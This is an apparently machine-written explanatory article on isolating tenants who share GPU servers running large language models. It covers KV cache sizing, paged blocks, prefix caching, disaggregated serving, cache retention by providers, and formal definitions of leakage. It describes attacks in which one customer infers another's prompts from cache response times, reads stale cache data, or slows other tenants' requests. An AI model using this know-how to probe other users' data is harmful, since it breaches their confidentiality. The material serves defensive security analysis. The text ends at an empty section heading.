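# Security isolation in shared GPU serving of large language models with growing context windows

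## How one GPU server handles many users' prompts

Security isolation in shared GPU serving means keeping each customer's data and computation separate from other customers' while they all use the same language model on the same hardware. Companies that host large language models usually load one copy of a model onto a group of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, and send many customers' requests through it together. Each customer sharing the hardware is called a tenant.

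The serving engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the model, provides most of the separation between tenants on such a server. It decides when each request runs, where its data goes in GPU memory, and which answer belongs to which request. vLLM and SGLang are two popular open-source engines, and much of the research on isolation uses one or both. The amount of data the engine must keep separate depends on the context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model accepts in one request, counting both prompt and answer. Early GPT-style models had windows of one or two thousand tokens (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*), while several current models accept a million.

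### From prompt to answer

Suppose two companies, tenants A and B, each send a prompt to the same server at about the same time. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes how vLLM's code handled such requests as of August 2025. The server splits each prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a number. It gives the request a unique ID and places it in a waiting queue. If the operator runs several copies of the model, a load balancer picks the copy with the least outstanding work. From then on, the ID links the request's tokens, memory and answer to the right customer.

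The model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt's tokens, many at a time, and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token, and it consists mostly of prefill and waiting in the queue.

Both phases rely on attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In every attention layer the model computes three vectors for each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the token at position *t*, the layer compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to *t* and takes a weighted average of their values:

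output(*t*) = Σ *w*(*t*,*i*) · *v*(*i*), summed over *i* ≤ *t*, where the weights *w*(*t*,*i*) are the softmax of *q*(*t*)·*k*(*i*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and the softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when later tokens arrive, so the engine stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again for every new token. The cache holds what the model needs from the earlier conversation, though not as plain text. If B's request read A's part of the cache by mistake, A's prompt would affect B's answer.

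Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, which with ordinary attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. Decode does little arithmetic per token but has to read the model's weights and the request's whole KV cache from memory each time. For a prompt of *S* tokens and an answer of *T* tokens, Li and colleagues put the total number of cached positions read at *TS* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2. A model with 70 billion parameters that writes 32,000 tokens after a prompt of 128,000 reads about 1.5 petabytes of keys and values.

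### Steps, batches and the token budget

The engine works in steps, each of which runs the model once over a batch of requests. It can change the batch after every step, so it can start on B's request before it finishes A's. Engineers call this continuous batching. A token budget caps how many tokens one step may process. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, compared the schedulers of the main engines and found default budgets from 768 to 16,384 tokens. vLLM chooses between 2,048 and 16,384 according to the GPU's memory. By default, all of these schedulers admit waiting requests in order of arrival.

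Suppose a server has a budget of 2,048 tokens per step. Tenant A sends a prompt of 5,000 tokens, and tenant B sends one of 300 a moment later. A's prompt fills the first two steps. The third step processes A's remaining 904 tokens and all 300 of B's, and both tenants get their first output token when it ends. In the fourth step, each request uses only one token of the budget, which leaves 2,046 for new prompts. B's waiting time depends on the length of A's prompt. If A had sent 50,000 tokens, B's first token would have come after step 25 instead of step 3.

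vLLM processes requests in prefill and requests in decode in the same step, whereas SGLang puts the two phases in separate batches. Either way, requests queue for the same GPU.

In each step, vLLM concatenates the tokens of all requests into one long sequence. According to Gordic, position numbers and attention masks, which mark the tokens each token may attend to, confine every request to its own part of that sequence. At this point, A's tokens are therefore separated from B's by a set of index values that the engine prepares anew for each step. After the model runs, the engine picks a next token for each request, appends it to that request's record and checks whether the answer is complete. An output process then sends the token back over the request's connection.

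Providers have a strong economic motive for mixing users' requests this way. During decode, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory whether it is producing one token for one customer or 64 tokens for 64 customers. *Smaller, faster, safer*, an account of how the network company Cloudflare hosts open models, gives measurements for Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The system produced 125 tokens per second when decoding one request and 2,192 when decoding 64 at once. The same hardware therefore produced more than 17 times as many tokens per second, and each of the 64 customers still received about 34 per second, well above reading speed.

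A private copy would also be expensive. The closely related Kimi K2.5 has about 560 GB of weights and needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs just to load, as Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov report in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*. A tenant with a few requests an hour would leave those GPUs idle nearly all day. Any defence that reserves hardware for one tenant has to be weighed against this cost.

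### How large the KV cache gets

For a model with standard attention, the size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The factor of 2 accounts for both keys and values. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and stores a key vector and a value vector for each KV head. The head dimension is the length of each vector.

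Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, makes a convenient example. Its 32 layers each have 32 query heads but only 8 KV heads, because four query heads share each KV head, and *RefineKV* (2026), a study of cache compression, gives the head dimension as 128. In 16-bit precision each value takes two bytes:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

A prompt that fills the model's window of 131,072 tokens therefore needs 16 GiB of memory. With the same design, a single request of 1,048,576 tokens, which newer models can handle but this one cannot, would need 128 GiB. *MosaicKV* (2026) reports matching figures for eight simultaneous requests, with 128 GB needed at 128,000 tokens each, or eight times the size of the model's weights, and 1 TB at a million tokens each.

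An H100 has about 80 GB of memory. The weights of this fairly small model take up 16 GB, which leaves room for fewer than four full-length requests. A 70-billion-parameter model of the same family has 80 layers and needs 40 GiB for a single request of 128K tokens. Memory, more than arithmetic, often limits how many tenants fit on a server.

Developers shrink the cache in two ways. One is to store each value in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the cache. On Kimi K2.6, this raised the context that Cloudflare could hold in memory from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million. The other is to change attention itself so that the model stores less per token. DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. The vLLM team estimates its cache at 9.62 GiB for a million tokens in 16-bit precision, against 83.9 GiB for a model built like DeepSeek's previous generation.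 Storing the values in 8 and 4 bits roughly halves the 9.62 GiB. For a later version, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the context, so that part takes less than 1 GiB for a million tokens.

The formula above therefore gives an upper range for current models. Smaller caches can allow more customers' data to be held on the same GPUs. Cloudflare's 16-bit cache ran out of room at 32 simultaneous requests, while the 8-bit cache continued to 64.

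### Blocks and block tables

The length of an answer cannot be known in advance, so earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory per request, often enough for the longest possible answer, and much of it stayed empty. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper behind vLLM, proposed dividing the KV cache into small, fixed-size blocks that can lie anywhere in GPU memory. Most large engines now work this way.

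A block, which some engines call a page, holds 16 tokens by default in vLLM, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. For DeepSeek V4, vLLM uses 256-token blocks. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 16-token block takes up 2 MiB, and a request that fills the context window uses 8,192 blocks.

*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the bookkeeping that keeps these blocks apart. At start-up, the engine reserves one large buffer in GPU memory. A block pool records each block's reference count, which is the number of requests using it. For each request, a block table lists the blocks that hold its tokens, in order. The engine builds this table in the server's ordinary memory and copies the relevant rows to the GPU before the model runs. The attention code on the GPU then reads and writes whichever blocks the table lists.

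The GPU's memory management treats the whole buffer as a single valid allocation. If an entry in A's block table wrongly points to one of B's blocks, the address is still legal, so the hardware raises no error.

When a request ends, the engine lowers the reference count of each of its blocks by one. Blocks that reach zero join the back of a queue of free blocks, and new requests take blocks from the front. The engine doesn't erase the keys and values, so they stay in the block until the next request's tokens overwrite them. This is safe as long as every position is correctly filled before a request reads it. Cheong and colleagues reproduced a bug in which the engine counted a block as loaded when it was not, and the request then read the block's previous contents.

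### Prefix caching

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions, a long document or the earlier turns of a conversation. If the engine can detect a repeated opening, it can reuse the blocks of old keys and values left in place and skip that part of prefill. This is called prefix caching, and vLLM turns it on by default.

Reuse has to start at the beginning of the prompt because, from the second layer on, a token's key and value depend on every token before it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question "How do you do?", in which the two occurrences of "do" have different cache entries. For the same reason, if a paragraph appears in two prompts after different text, the engine can't reuse its cache entries from one prompt in the other.

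To find matching blocks, vLLM gives each full block an identifying key, a different thing from the key vectors of attention. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine's design document, builds it from the key of the block before:

key(*n*) = hash( key(*n* − 1), tokens in block *n*, extras )

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, practically unique number, and vLLM uses SHA-256 unless the operator picks another. The extras distinguish prompts that have the same tokens but different content, such as different images. They can also include a cache salt, a value that stops requests with different salts from matching. Because each key contains the previous one, a match on block 3 implies that blocks 1 and 2 also match. If two different texts produced the same key, one request would reuse the other's blocks. The design document warns that faster, non-cryptographic hash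 functions make this more likely and could leak private information between tenants.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows what two tenants share. Tenant A asks the model to imagine it is an IT expert and explain how to install Windows. Tenant B sends the same sentence with "Linux" in place of "Windows". For simplicity, each word here counts as one token and each block holds four tokens.

| Position in prompt | Tokens | Key computed from | A's block in memory | B's block in memory |
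|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagine you are an | these tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | IT expert and tell | key 1 and these tokens | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | me how to install | key 2 and these tokens | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Windows (A) / Linux (B) | no key until the block is full | 3 | 4 |

Request A arrives first, and the engine processes all 13 tokens. When request B arrives, the engine looks up the keys of B's three full blocks, finds all three, and adds blocks 0, 1 and 2 to B's block table. This raises each block's reference count to two. The engine then prefills only B's one remaining token, "Linux". Neither request may write to the shared blocks, and each continues in its own block.

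Suppose the pool has ten blocks, numbered 0 to 9, and each answer is short enough to fit in its request's fourth block. A finishes first and releases only block 3, since B still needs A's other blocks. When B finishes, its blocks join the queue in reverse order, because the end of a prompt is less likely to recur than its opening. The queue is now 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 3, 4, 2, 1, 0. A third tenant, C, sends an unrelated prompt of 25 tokens and takes the first seven blocks, including A's old block 3 and B's old block 4. C's last prompt token overwrites the first position in block 4. The other three positions still contain B's data until C's answer overwrites them, and only the recorded length of C's request stops the attention code from reading that far. Blocks 0, 1 and 2 remain available to anyone who sends the same opening.

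With vLLM's real block size of 16, the two 13-word prompts would share nothing because neither would fill a block, so reuse in practice requires somewhat longer prompts. SGLang organises its cache as a radix tree, in which prompts with the same beginning share a branch until they diverge.

The savings are large in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues write that Cloudflare asked its heaviest internal users to label requests from the same session so that they would be sent where their cache was already stored. The share of input tokens found in the cache rose from 60% to 80% at peak times, which halved the share the servers still had to compute.

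The key doesn't identify who sent the text, so unless the operator adds a salt or some other boundary, B's request will match A's blocks as readily as B's own. Sun and Xiao call the reuse of another account's block a cross-tenant hit, and the reuse of one's own a self-hit. In both cases the tenant receives the correct answer to its own prompt sooner, and the faster response reveals something about what the cache contained. For this reason, commercial services commonly limit reuse to one organisation, workspace or account.

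### Prefill and decode on separate machines

So far A and B have shared one server from start to finish, but large services often split the work between two groups of machines. In disaggregated serving, one group does prefill and sends the finished KV cache over a network to the other, which does decode. A long prefill then no longer delays answers that other customers are already receiving. Hao AI Lab (2025), whose DistServe was an early system of this type, reports that a single large prefill on a shared GPU slows each output token by a factor of 2 to 30. When Cloudflare made the change, its 90th-percentile time per token fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30 milliseconds on the same number of GPUs.

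Sources differ on how common this arrangement is. Hao AI Lab wrote in November 2025 that almost every production-grade serving framework runs on it, and *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls it the standard architecture for large-scale serving. *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) finds that large-scale deployment remains limited because the systems are complex to tune. The most likely explanation seems to be that frameworks have added the feature faster than operators have adopted it. The two more enthusiastic accounts come from groups that helped develop the technique.

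The main change for isolation is that one server must send the KV cache to another. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports that one copy of MiniMax-M2.5, a model with standard attention, generated KV data at about 60 gigabits per second on eight GPUs while processing prompts of 32,000 tokens. MiMo-V2-Flash, which uses full attention in only some of its layers, generated less than 5 gigabits per second. Each server needs its own block table, and the transfer must put each of A's blocks where the receiving server will read it for A's request.

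Some operators pool the cache across a cluster, partly on solid-state drives. In Cloudflare's system, a prefill server can reuse cache blocks that another server computed for an earlier request. A's keys and values may then be in the memory of two GPU servers and in a store that every server in the cluster can read.

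## What isolation between tenants means

Tenants A and B now share a queue, a batch, a pool of memory and possibly some cached blocks, so isolation can't simply mean that their data lies in separate places. ITU's *Cloud computing*, a volume of standards from the International Telecommunication Union, sets a high bar: users in one tenancy should be completely unaware that another tenancy exists. A busy GPU server can't meet it, because B's answers slow down when A sends a long prompt. What a shared server can aim for is a set of three narrower demands:

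- **Confidentiality:** no tenant learns another tenant's data.
- **Integrity:** no tenant changes another tenant's results.
- **Availability:** no tenant denies another tenant service.

An ordinary customer can break isolation between tenants, by accident or on purpose. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a tool that sends many overlapping, valid requests to a live server and looks for crashes, stalls and corrupted answers. The tool found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, 10 of which the engines' developers have confirmed. In one case, a request read stale KV cache data, and its answer contained a wrong value copied from another request. In another, a single unusual request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first token and then stopped their progress, while the server reported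 no error.

A single fault can violate both integrity and confidentiality. vLLM lets an application supply its own identifier for an image so that the engine doesn't have to hash the file. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that if two tenants use the same identifier for different images, the engine uses whichever image arrived first for both. The later tenant then gets an answer that describes the other tenant's image. This is an integrity failure because the answer is about the wrong image, and a confidentiality failure because the image belongs to someone else.

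Availability is a matter of degree because tenants in a shared queue always delay each other a little. Keeping tenants from matching each other's cached text doesn't remove the problem. In the system described in *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026), no group of users can match another group's cached text, but all groups draw blocks from the same pool. A group that keeps sending new prompts can therefore push out everyone else's blocks and force them to repeat prefill. The proposed remedy counts this pressure against the group that causes it and still lets any group borrow idle memory. A reasonable general requirement seems to be that tenants may compete for capacity, but none should be able to shift most of the burden it creates onto the others.

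### Isolation is not privacy from the provider

All three demands concern tenants' effects on each other. A provider could meet them fully and still keep a copy of every prompt. Making prompts unreadable to the provider would not be enough to isolate tenants, because one customer could still infer what another has sent from a cache's response times.

Keeping a tenant's data from other tenants often requires a different mechanism from keeping it from the provider. *Security Model*, from the model developer Cohere, describes an encrypted service that uses hardware-protected memory to keep out the cloud company and Cohere's own staff, and dedicated machines for each customer to keep out other tenants. Studies of privacy from the provider may not cover other tenants at all. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), for example, models only a client and a cloud provider.

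### Who the attacker might be

Any claim of isolation depends on what the attacker can do. The weakest attacker considered here is an ordinary API customer, who can send requests and observe the responses but has no access to the server's memory, files or operating system. Even such a customer can slow down other tenants. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attacker who does this by timing the tokens in its own responses and sending several long prompts at once, without knowing the model's parameters or the engine's internal state. An attacker can get around per-account limits by opening several accounts, but limits on each legal entity or payment method are harder to get around.

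A customer who runs their own code on the same machine has more ways to attack other customers. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) makes this distinction for models running on personal computers, where a browser extension or code-editor plugin may run under the same user account as the model server. Such a program may be able to recover prompt text left in memory after the model has answered. Cloud providers normally put stronger barriers between customers' programs, but the serving engine may add none of its own. When vLLM spreads a model over several machines with the Ray framework, it gives anyone who can run code in that cluster the same level of trust as the server itself.

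The next type of attacker controls the host, meaning the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine into virtual machines). According to Cohere, this attacker can read everything in the host's memory unless the hardware encrypts it. Encryption can protect confidentiality, but nothing running on the host can guarantee availability, because the attacker can still stop or restart the machine.

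The provider controls the hosts, the serving engine, the account records, the routing and the model. Researchers commonly assume an "honest-but-curious" provider, which runs the service as promised but may study the prompts. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a malicious provider could also serve a cheaper model than the customer paid for, return stored answers without running the model, or alter answers to steer the customer's decisions. Isolation between tenants requires a provider that at least tries to run the engine correctly, because the engine does most of the separating.

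Someone watching encrypted network traffic can also infer information from packet sizes and timing. This attack works just as well against a customer with a private GPU, so it is outside the topic of shared serving.

### Non-interference

Computer security has an exact way to express the demand for confidentiality. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced non-interference in 1982, and Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, puts the idea simply: A does not interfere with B if nothing A does can influence what B sees afterwards. To test this, take the history *h* of everything all users have done and delete the actions of users who should have no influence on B. Rushby calls the deletion a purge. The system is secure if B's next action *a* always gets the same response either way:

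output(*h*, *a*) = output(purge(*h*), *a*)

Ordinary GPU servers fail this test if response time counts as part of the output. In the earlier scheduling example, B received its first token after step 3 because A's long prompt was ahead in the queue. Without A's request in the history, B would have received that token after step 1. B learns from the delay that somebody else was using the server, but learns nothing about what A wrote.

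For shared serving, a more useful requirement is that what one tenant observes must not depend on another tenant's secret text. A tenant may visibly take up capacity, as long as the effect is the same whatever its secret text is.

### Comparing two worlds

Sun and Xiao make this requirement measurable by comparing two hypothetical runs of the same service. In the hit world, the victim's account sends a secret text *S*. In the miss world, the account replaces every occurrence of *S* with text of the same length that nobody else uses. Everything else about the two runs starts out the same, including the other customers. The attacker, who already has a guess at *S*, sends a request that begins with it. If accounts share a cache, this probe finds the text cached in the hit world but not in the miss world.

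The attacker may use everything it receives: the time and content of each piece of output, token counts, error codes, headers and bills. This record, which Sun and Xiao call the attacker's view, covers all of its requests and not just the probe, because time saved on one request can affect the timing of others. The attacker may hold several accounts that the provider may be unable to link, but their combined rate limits apply. Together, the accounts can send at most *b* + *rt* requests in any period of length *t*, where *b* is the permitted burst and *r* the steady rate. Similar caps apply to input tokens and requests in progress.

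The definition also requires that the victim's answers have fixed lengths and that its later requests not depend on the content of earlier answers. Otherwise, a secret that led to a longer answer would keep the server busy for longer, and other tenants might notice even if every account had its own cache. Real answers vary in length, so a service that meets the definition could still leak information through its customers' own behaviour.

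Timing is noisy, so the attacker's view varies from run to run even within one world. The definition therefore compares two probability distributions, *P* for the hit world and *Q* for the miss world, by their total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event *E*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*E*) − *Q*(*E*)| = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

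The maximum is over all events, and the sum is over all possible views *x*. Suppose the attacker can only tell whether a response was fast, medium or slow. The probabilities of these three views are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the hit world, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the miss world. The distance is then ½ (0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6. A distance of 0 means the worlds look identical to the attacker, and a distance of 1 means the attacker can always tell them apart.

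The same number describes how well the attacker can guess. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined an attacker's advantage when they studied whether a given record had been part of a model's training data. Applied to a cache, and with one probe per secret, it becomes the one-shot advantage:

advantage = Pr(answers "cached" | cached) − Pr(answers "cached" | not cached)

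The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the three-speed example, an attacker that answers "cached" only after a fast response has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which equals the total variation distance. No rule can do better, because every rule chooses a set of views for which the attacker answers "cached", and the total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all such sets. Sun and Xiao count only a single probe. The attacker would often learn less from a second probe, since the first may have put the text in the cache.

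A service satisfies the definition at level ε if the distance is at most ε for every victim that meets the conditions, every set of attacking accounts within the rate limits, and every pattern of other traffic. Those patterns include no other traffic at all, because an attacker can wait until the server is otherwise idle. This makes ε a worst-case bound, and an attack on a busy server may be less effective.

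Limiting an attacker's advantage on a yes-or-no question about one text also limits how well they can make other guesses. For example, an attacker might be choosing between ten equally likely texts of the same length that differ in a single block. If the one-shot advantage for that block is at most 0.01, the chance of picking the right text is at most 11.8% under Sun and Xiao's bound, compared with 10% for a blind guess. The bound assumes that the provider's software reads prompts only to look them up in the cache. A content filter whose running time depended on the text would need a separate test.

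The definition covers only what an attacker can learn. Integrity and availability need other tests, which check whether the attacker can corrupt or delay a victim's answers.

### What a positive answer is worth

An attack with an advantage close to 1 can still produce many false alarms. For example, an attack with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an advantage of 0.98. If the attacker tries 10,000 candidate texts and 100 of them are cached, the attack correctly reports 99 of those as cached, but it also reports 99 of the 9,900 uncached texts as cached, so only half of its "cached" reports are right.

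In general, if a fraction *p* of the candidates is cached, the probability that a positive answer is right is

*p* · TPR / ( *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR )

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With half the candidates cached, the same attack is right 99% of the time. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue for reporting this probability alongside the advantage, because in most practical cases only a small share of the candidates are members of the group the attacker is looking for.

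Two attacks with the same advantage can differ in how often their positive results are right, depending on the kind of errors they make. An attack that finds 98% of cached texts with no false positives has an advantage of 0.98, and its positive results are always right. An attack that finds every cached text but has a false-positive rate of 2% has the same advantage. If 1 in 100 candidate texts is cached, only about a third of that attack's positive results are right.

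In experiments with up to half of a server's capacity in use, Sun and Xiao counted one false positive in 782 trials where the text was not cached, and 732 correct positives in 733 trials where it was. At these observed rates, a positive answer is about 89% reliable when 1 candidate text in 100 is cached. One false positive is too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, so they use a cautious upper limit of 0.61%, which makes a positive answer at least 62% reliable. That lower bound falls to 14% when 1 candidate in 1,000 is cached. An attacker with a short list of likely texts can therefore trust a positive answer much more than one testing thousands.

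### Hard cases

If B notices that the server is busy, that is a violation under Rushby's test but not under the two-world comparison, because the victim is equally active in both worlds. The victim's prompt lengths are also the same in both, so the definition doesn't protect them either. Most customers can probably accept these leaks, although knowing when memory is nearly full can help an attacker time a denial of service. A customer whose level of activity is secret needs separate hardware.

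Two employees who use the same company account are harder to classify as one tenant or two. If one of them discovers from a fast response that the other has asked about planned layoffs, the provider sees only an account reusing its own cache. Sun and Xiao's definition excludes this case because it does not allow the attacker to use the victim's account, but the company may still regard it as a serious leak. The relevant unit is the trust domain, a group of users who are allowed to see each other's data. A small firm might be a single trust domain, while a larger one might want a boundary around its legal department. The ITU similarly notes that one cloud customer can contain several tenants, such as different departments. In vLLM, whoever sets the cache salt chooses the boundary by making the salt unique to each user or common to a group.

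The same gap is wider when a reseller sends many customers' requests through one account. The customers are strangers and may be competitors, but to the provider they look like one tenant reusing its own text. Isolation by account can then work as designed and still fail to protect these customers from one another. Only the reseller knows which requests belong to which customer, so it has to pass that information to the provider.

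Finally, an answer's wording can change because of the other requests in its batch. Different batches can lead to slightly different rounding, which may change which token the engine picks when two candidates are almost equally likely. The integrity demand, read literally, forbids this, since another tenant has changed B's result. Zhao and colleagues apply a more practical rule. They run the suspicious request again under controlled conditions and find the first token that differs. They treat the difference as harmless if the original token was nearly as likely as the new one, and as evidence of a fault if it was much less likely.

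That rule works for integrity but is too lenient for confidentiality, because the two-world comparison includes the text of every answer the attacker receives. If a cached secret changes how the engine groups requests, and the grouping changes the wording of the attacker's answers often enough to notice, the attacker can learn something about the secret even when the only change is a harmless-looking synonym.

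## How longer contexts enlarge what must be isolated

Longer context windows give a serving system more data to keep separate between tenants. Each request carries more private text and takes up more GPU memory. Providers then keep the request's KV cache longer, store copies in more places and move them between machines more often. Long prompts also delay other tenants and make cache hits easier to detect from response times. Engineers have measured the growth in memory, and providers publish how long and where they keep caches. The effect on how often tenants' data leaks is mostly inferred.

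### More text and memory in each request

*Powering the agents*, by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, says that a prompt to a coding agent can include an entire codebase and nearly fill the context window, which is 256,000 tokens for Kimi K2.5. If a fault gives tenant B access to tenant A's whole cache, B can see more when A's prompt is longer.

More blocks may also mean more chances for a mistake. With 16 tokens per block, a 300-token prompt needs 19 blocks and a 1,048,576-token prompt needs 65,536. If the engine had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of mixing up each block, it would make a mistake in about one in 53 million of the short prompts and one in 15,000 of the long ones. These odds are only illustrative, because real faults tend to follow particular events, such as a transfer or a paused request, and may not increase in proportion to the number of blocks.

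The growth in memory use is better established. Cloudflare finds that the KV cache usually fills GPU memory before the model's weights do. Its 8-bit cache for Kimi K2.6 can hold 137 requests of 10,000 tokens, but only five of 256,000. This partly helps isolation, because a tenant with very long prompts shares the GPU with fewer others at any moment.

Long prompts also push old data out of GPU memory sooner, because new requests take the blocks that have been free longest. Cloudflare reports that, with 4-bit weights, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 has room in GPU memory for about 1.18 million tokens and a prefill speed of 8,660 tokens per second. At that speed, new prompts could overwrite the whole space in a little over two minutes. An idle conversation would soon disappear from the GPU, which would help isolation if the GPU held the only copy. But operators serving agents have a strong reason to keep another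 copy elsewhere.

### Why agents need their caches kept

An agent is a program in which a model works through a task over many turns, calling tools and reading the results. According to documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each request in a coding agent contains everything from the earlier turns plus the latest exchange. The new part is often just a few lines.

Suppose each of 100 turns adds 2,000 tokens. The first prompt has 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000. Without caching, the servers have to process

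2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 prompt tokens

With caching, they process each token once, or 200,000 in total, although each new token still attends to all the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million ordinary input tokens, $10 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. At these prices, the input for this session costs about $81 without caching and $4 with it.

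All of these savings come from self-hits, since the agent only reuses text from its own earlier turns. A provider can therefore forbid cross-tenant hits and still give agents the full benefit. Long conversations justify keeping each tenant's cache for longer, but not sharing it with other tenants.

How long data stays in the cache depends on the length of the session as well as the advertised lifetime. Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes, but each use restarts it. If every turn in the example takes three minutes, the first 2,000 tokens stay in the cache for about five hours. Doubling the number of turns doubles both the amount of text and the length of the session, so total exposure, measured as stored tokens multiplied by time, roughly quadruples.

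### How long providers keep caches

Most published cache lifetimes fall between five minutes and 24 hours. Anthropic's start at five minutes, as do Amazon Bedrock's, according to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*. AWS also offers one hour on some models. OpenAI sets a minimum of 30 minutes on its newer models, while Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives only a maximum, which is 24 hours. DeepSeek usually clears an unused cache within a few hours to a few days.

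| Service | Lifetime of a cached prompt | Where the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 minutes, or 1 hour at extra cost; each use restarts it | Memory |
| AWS Bedrock | 5 minutes on many models, 1 hour on some; each use restarts it | The server that processed the request |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at extra cost; at most 24 hours | May include encrypted storage local to the GPU machine |
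| Google, enterprise platform | At most 24 hours after writing | Memory, then encrypted durable storage |
| DeepSeek | Usually a few hours to a few days after last use | Hard disk |

Choosing a short cache lifetime doesn't always mean early deletion. OpenAI's 30 minutes and 12 hours are how long a customer can count on the lower price for cached text, but the company may keep the data longer. Neither OpenAI nor Moonshot AI lets customers clear the cache manually. On Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4 use 24-hour retention by default, and customers can't switch them to the memory-only setting.

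Google recently began writing cached keys and values to durable storage when memory runs out on supported Vertex AI models, unless the customer turns this off. Under an earlier version of Google's terms, *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, the cache stayed in memory only. Google still uses only memory for automatic caching in the separate Gemini Developer API.

These retention periods don't depend on the length of the prompt, but a longer prompt fills memory sooner and takes more computation to process again, so both the provider and the customer gain more from keeping its cache.

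### Where caches go when GPU memory is full

When contexts or batches outgrow the GPU, engines move cache data to the host's memory, to local solid-state drives or across the network. Many operators manage these storage layers with LMCache, an open-source program. One test in *LMCache* (2025), the paper that describes the program, allowed up to 500 GB of host memory for the cache. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would hold about 3.8 million tokens, nearly eight times what fits beside the model's weights on an H100.

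Some copies may lie outside the caching software's control. *Characterizing Predictability-Latency Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache* (2026) compares two versions of LMCache. The older version reads and writes files through the Linux page cache, where the operating system keeps recently used file contents in memory. A block stored on disk may therefore also remain in host memory until the operating system evicts it. The newer version can bypass the page cache. The study is about speed, but these extra copies also matter to an operator who has promised to delete data on time.

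vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1*, published in September 2026, describes a closer link between GPU and host memory. The team wanted to serve GLM-5.3 on a single machine with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. When the GPU's block pool fills up, an engine has traditionally had two options. It can drop a request's cache and repeat prefill later, or it can move the blocks to host memory. With standard attention, a request whose blocks have moved can't continue until all of them are back on the GPU.

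GLM-5.3 uses sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer selects the most relevant earlier tokens and the model attends only to those. The engine can therefore leave most of a long conversation in host memory and copy just the selected entries to the GPU. This allowed the model to run with its full window of one million tokens on that machine.

vLLM doesn't wait for the GPU to fill up before making copies. As soon as a request completes a page, the engine queues a copy to host memory and continues to use the one on the GPU. A long conversation therefore has two copies almost from the start. The benchmark set aside 384 GiB of host memory for this purpose and another 128 GiB for other parts of the cache.

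The bookkeeping also becomes more detailed. One page of GPU memory can hold entries from many host blocks, and when one request gives up a page, another can take it. To keep A and B apart, the engine has to track the location of individual tokens as well as whole blocks. This probably leaves more room for error, though vLLM reports no such fault. Its benchmark measured speed, with requests limited to 142,000 tokens.

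Cloudflare's pooled cache adds copies on other machines. Chen and colleagues use Moonshot AI's Mooncake software, which copies cache data directly from one machine's memory to another's without involving the processor. Storing part of the cache on solid-state drives lets sessions stay cached longer.

The traffic between machines can grow much faster than the conversation. If the decode server keeps nothing between turns, the prefill server has to send it the whole cache each time. In the 100-turn example, with a cache of 128 KiB per token, these transfers would total about 1.3 TB, even though the final cache is only 26 GB. Prefix caching doesn't reduce this traffic, because the decode server needs the keys and values whether or not the prefill server recomputed them. Keeping the earlier blocks on the decode server would avoid most of the traffic, but would create another long-lived copy.

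### Rebuilding a prompt from its cache

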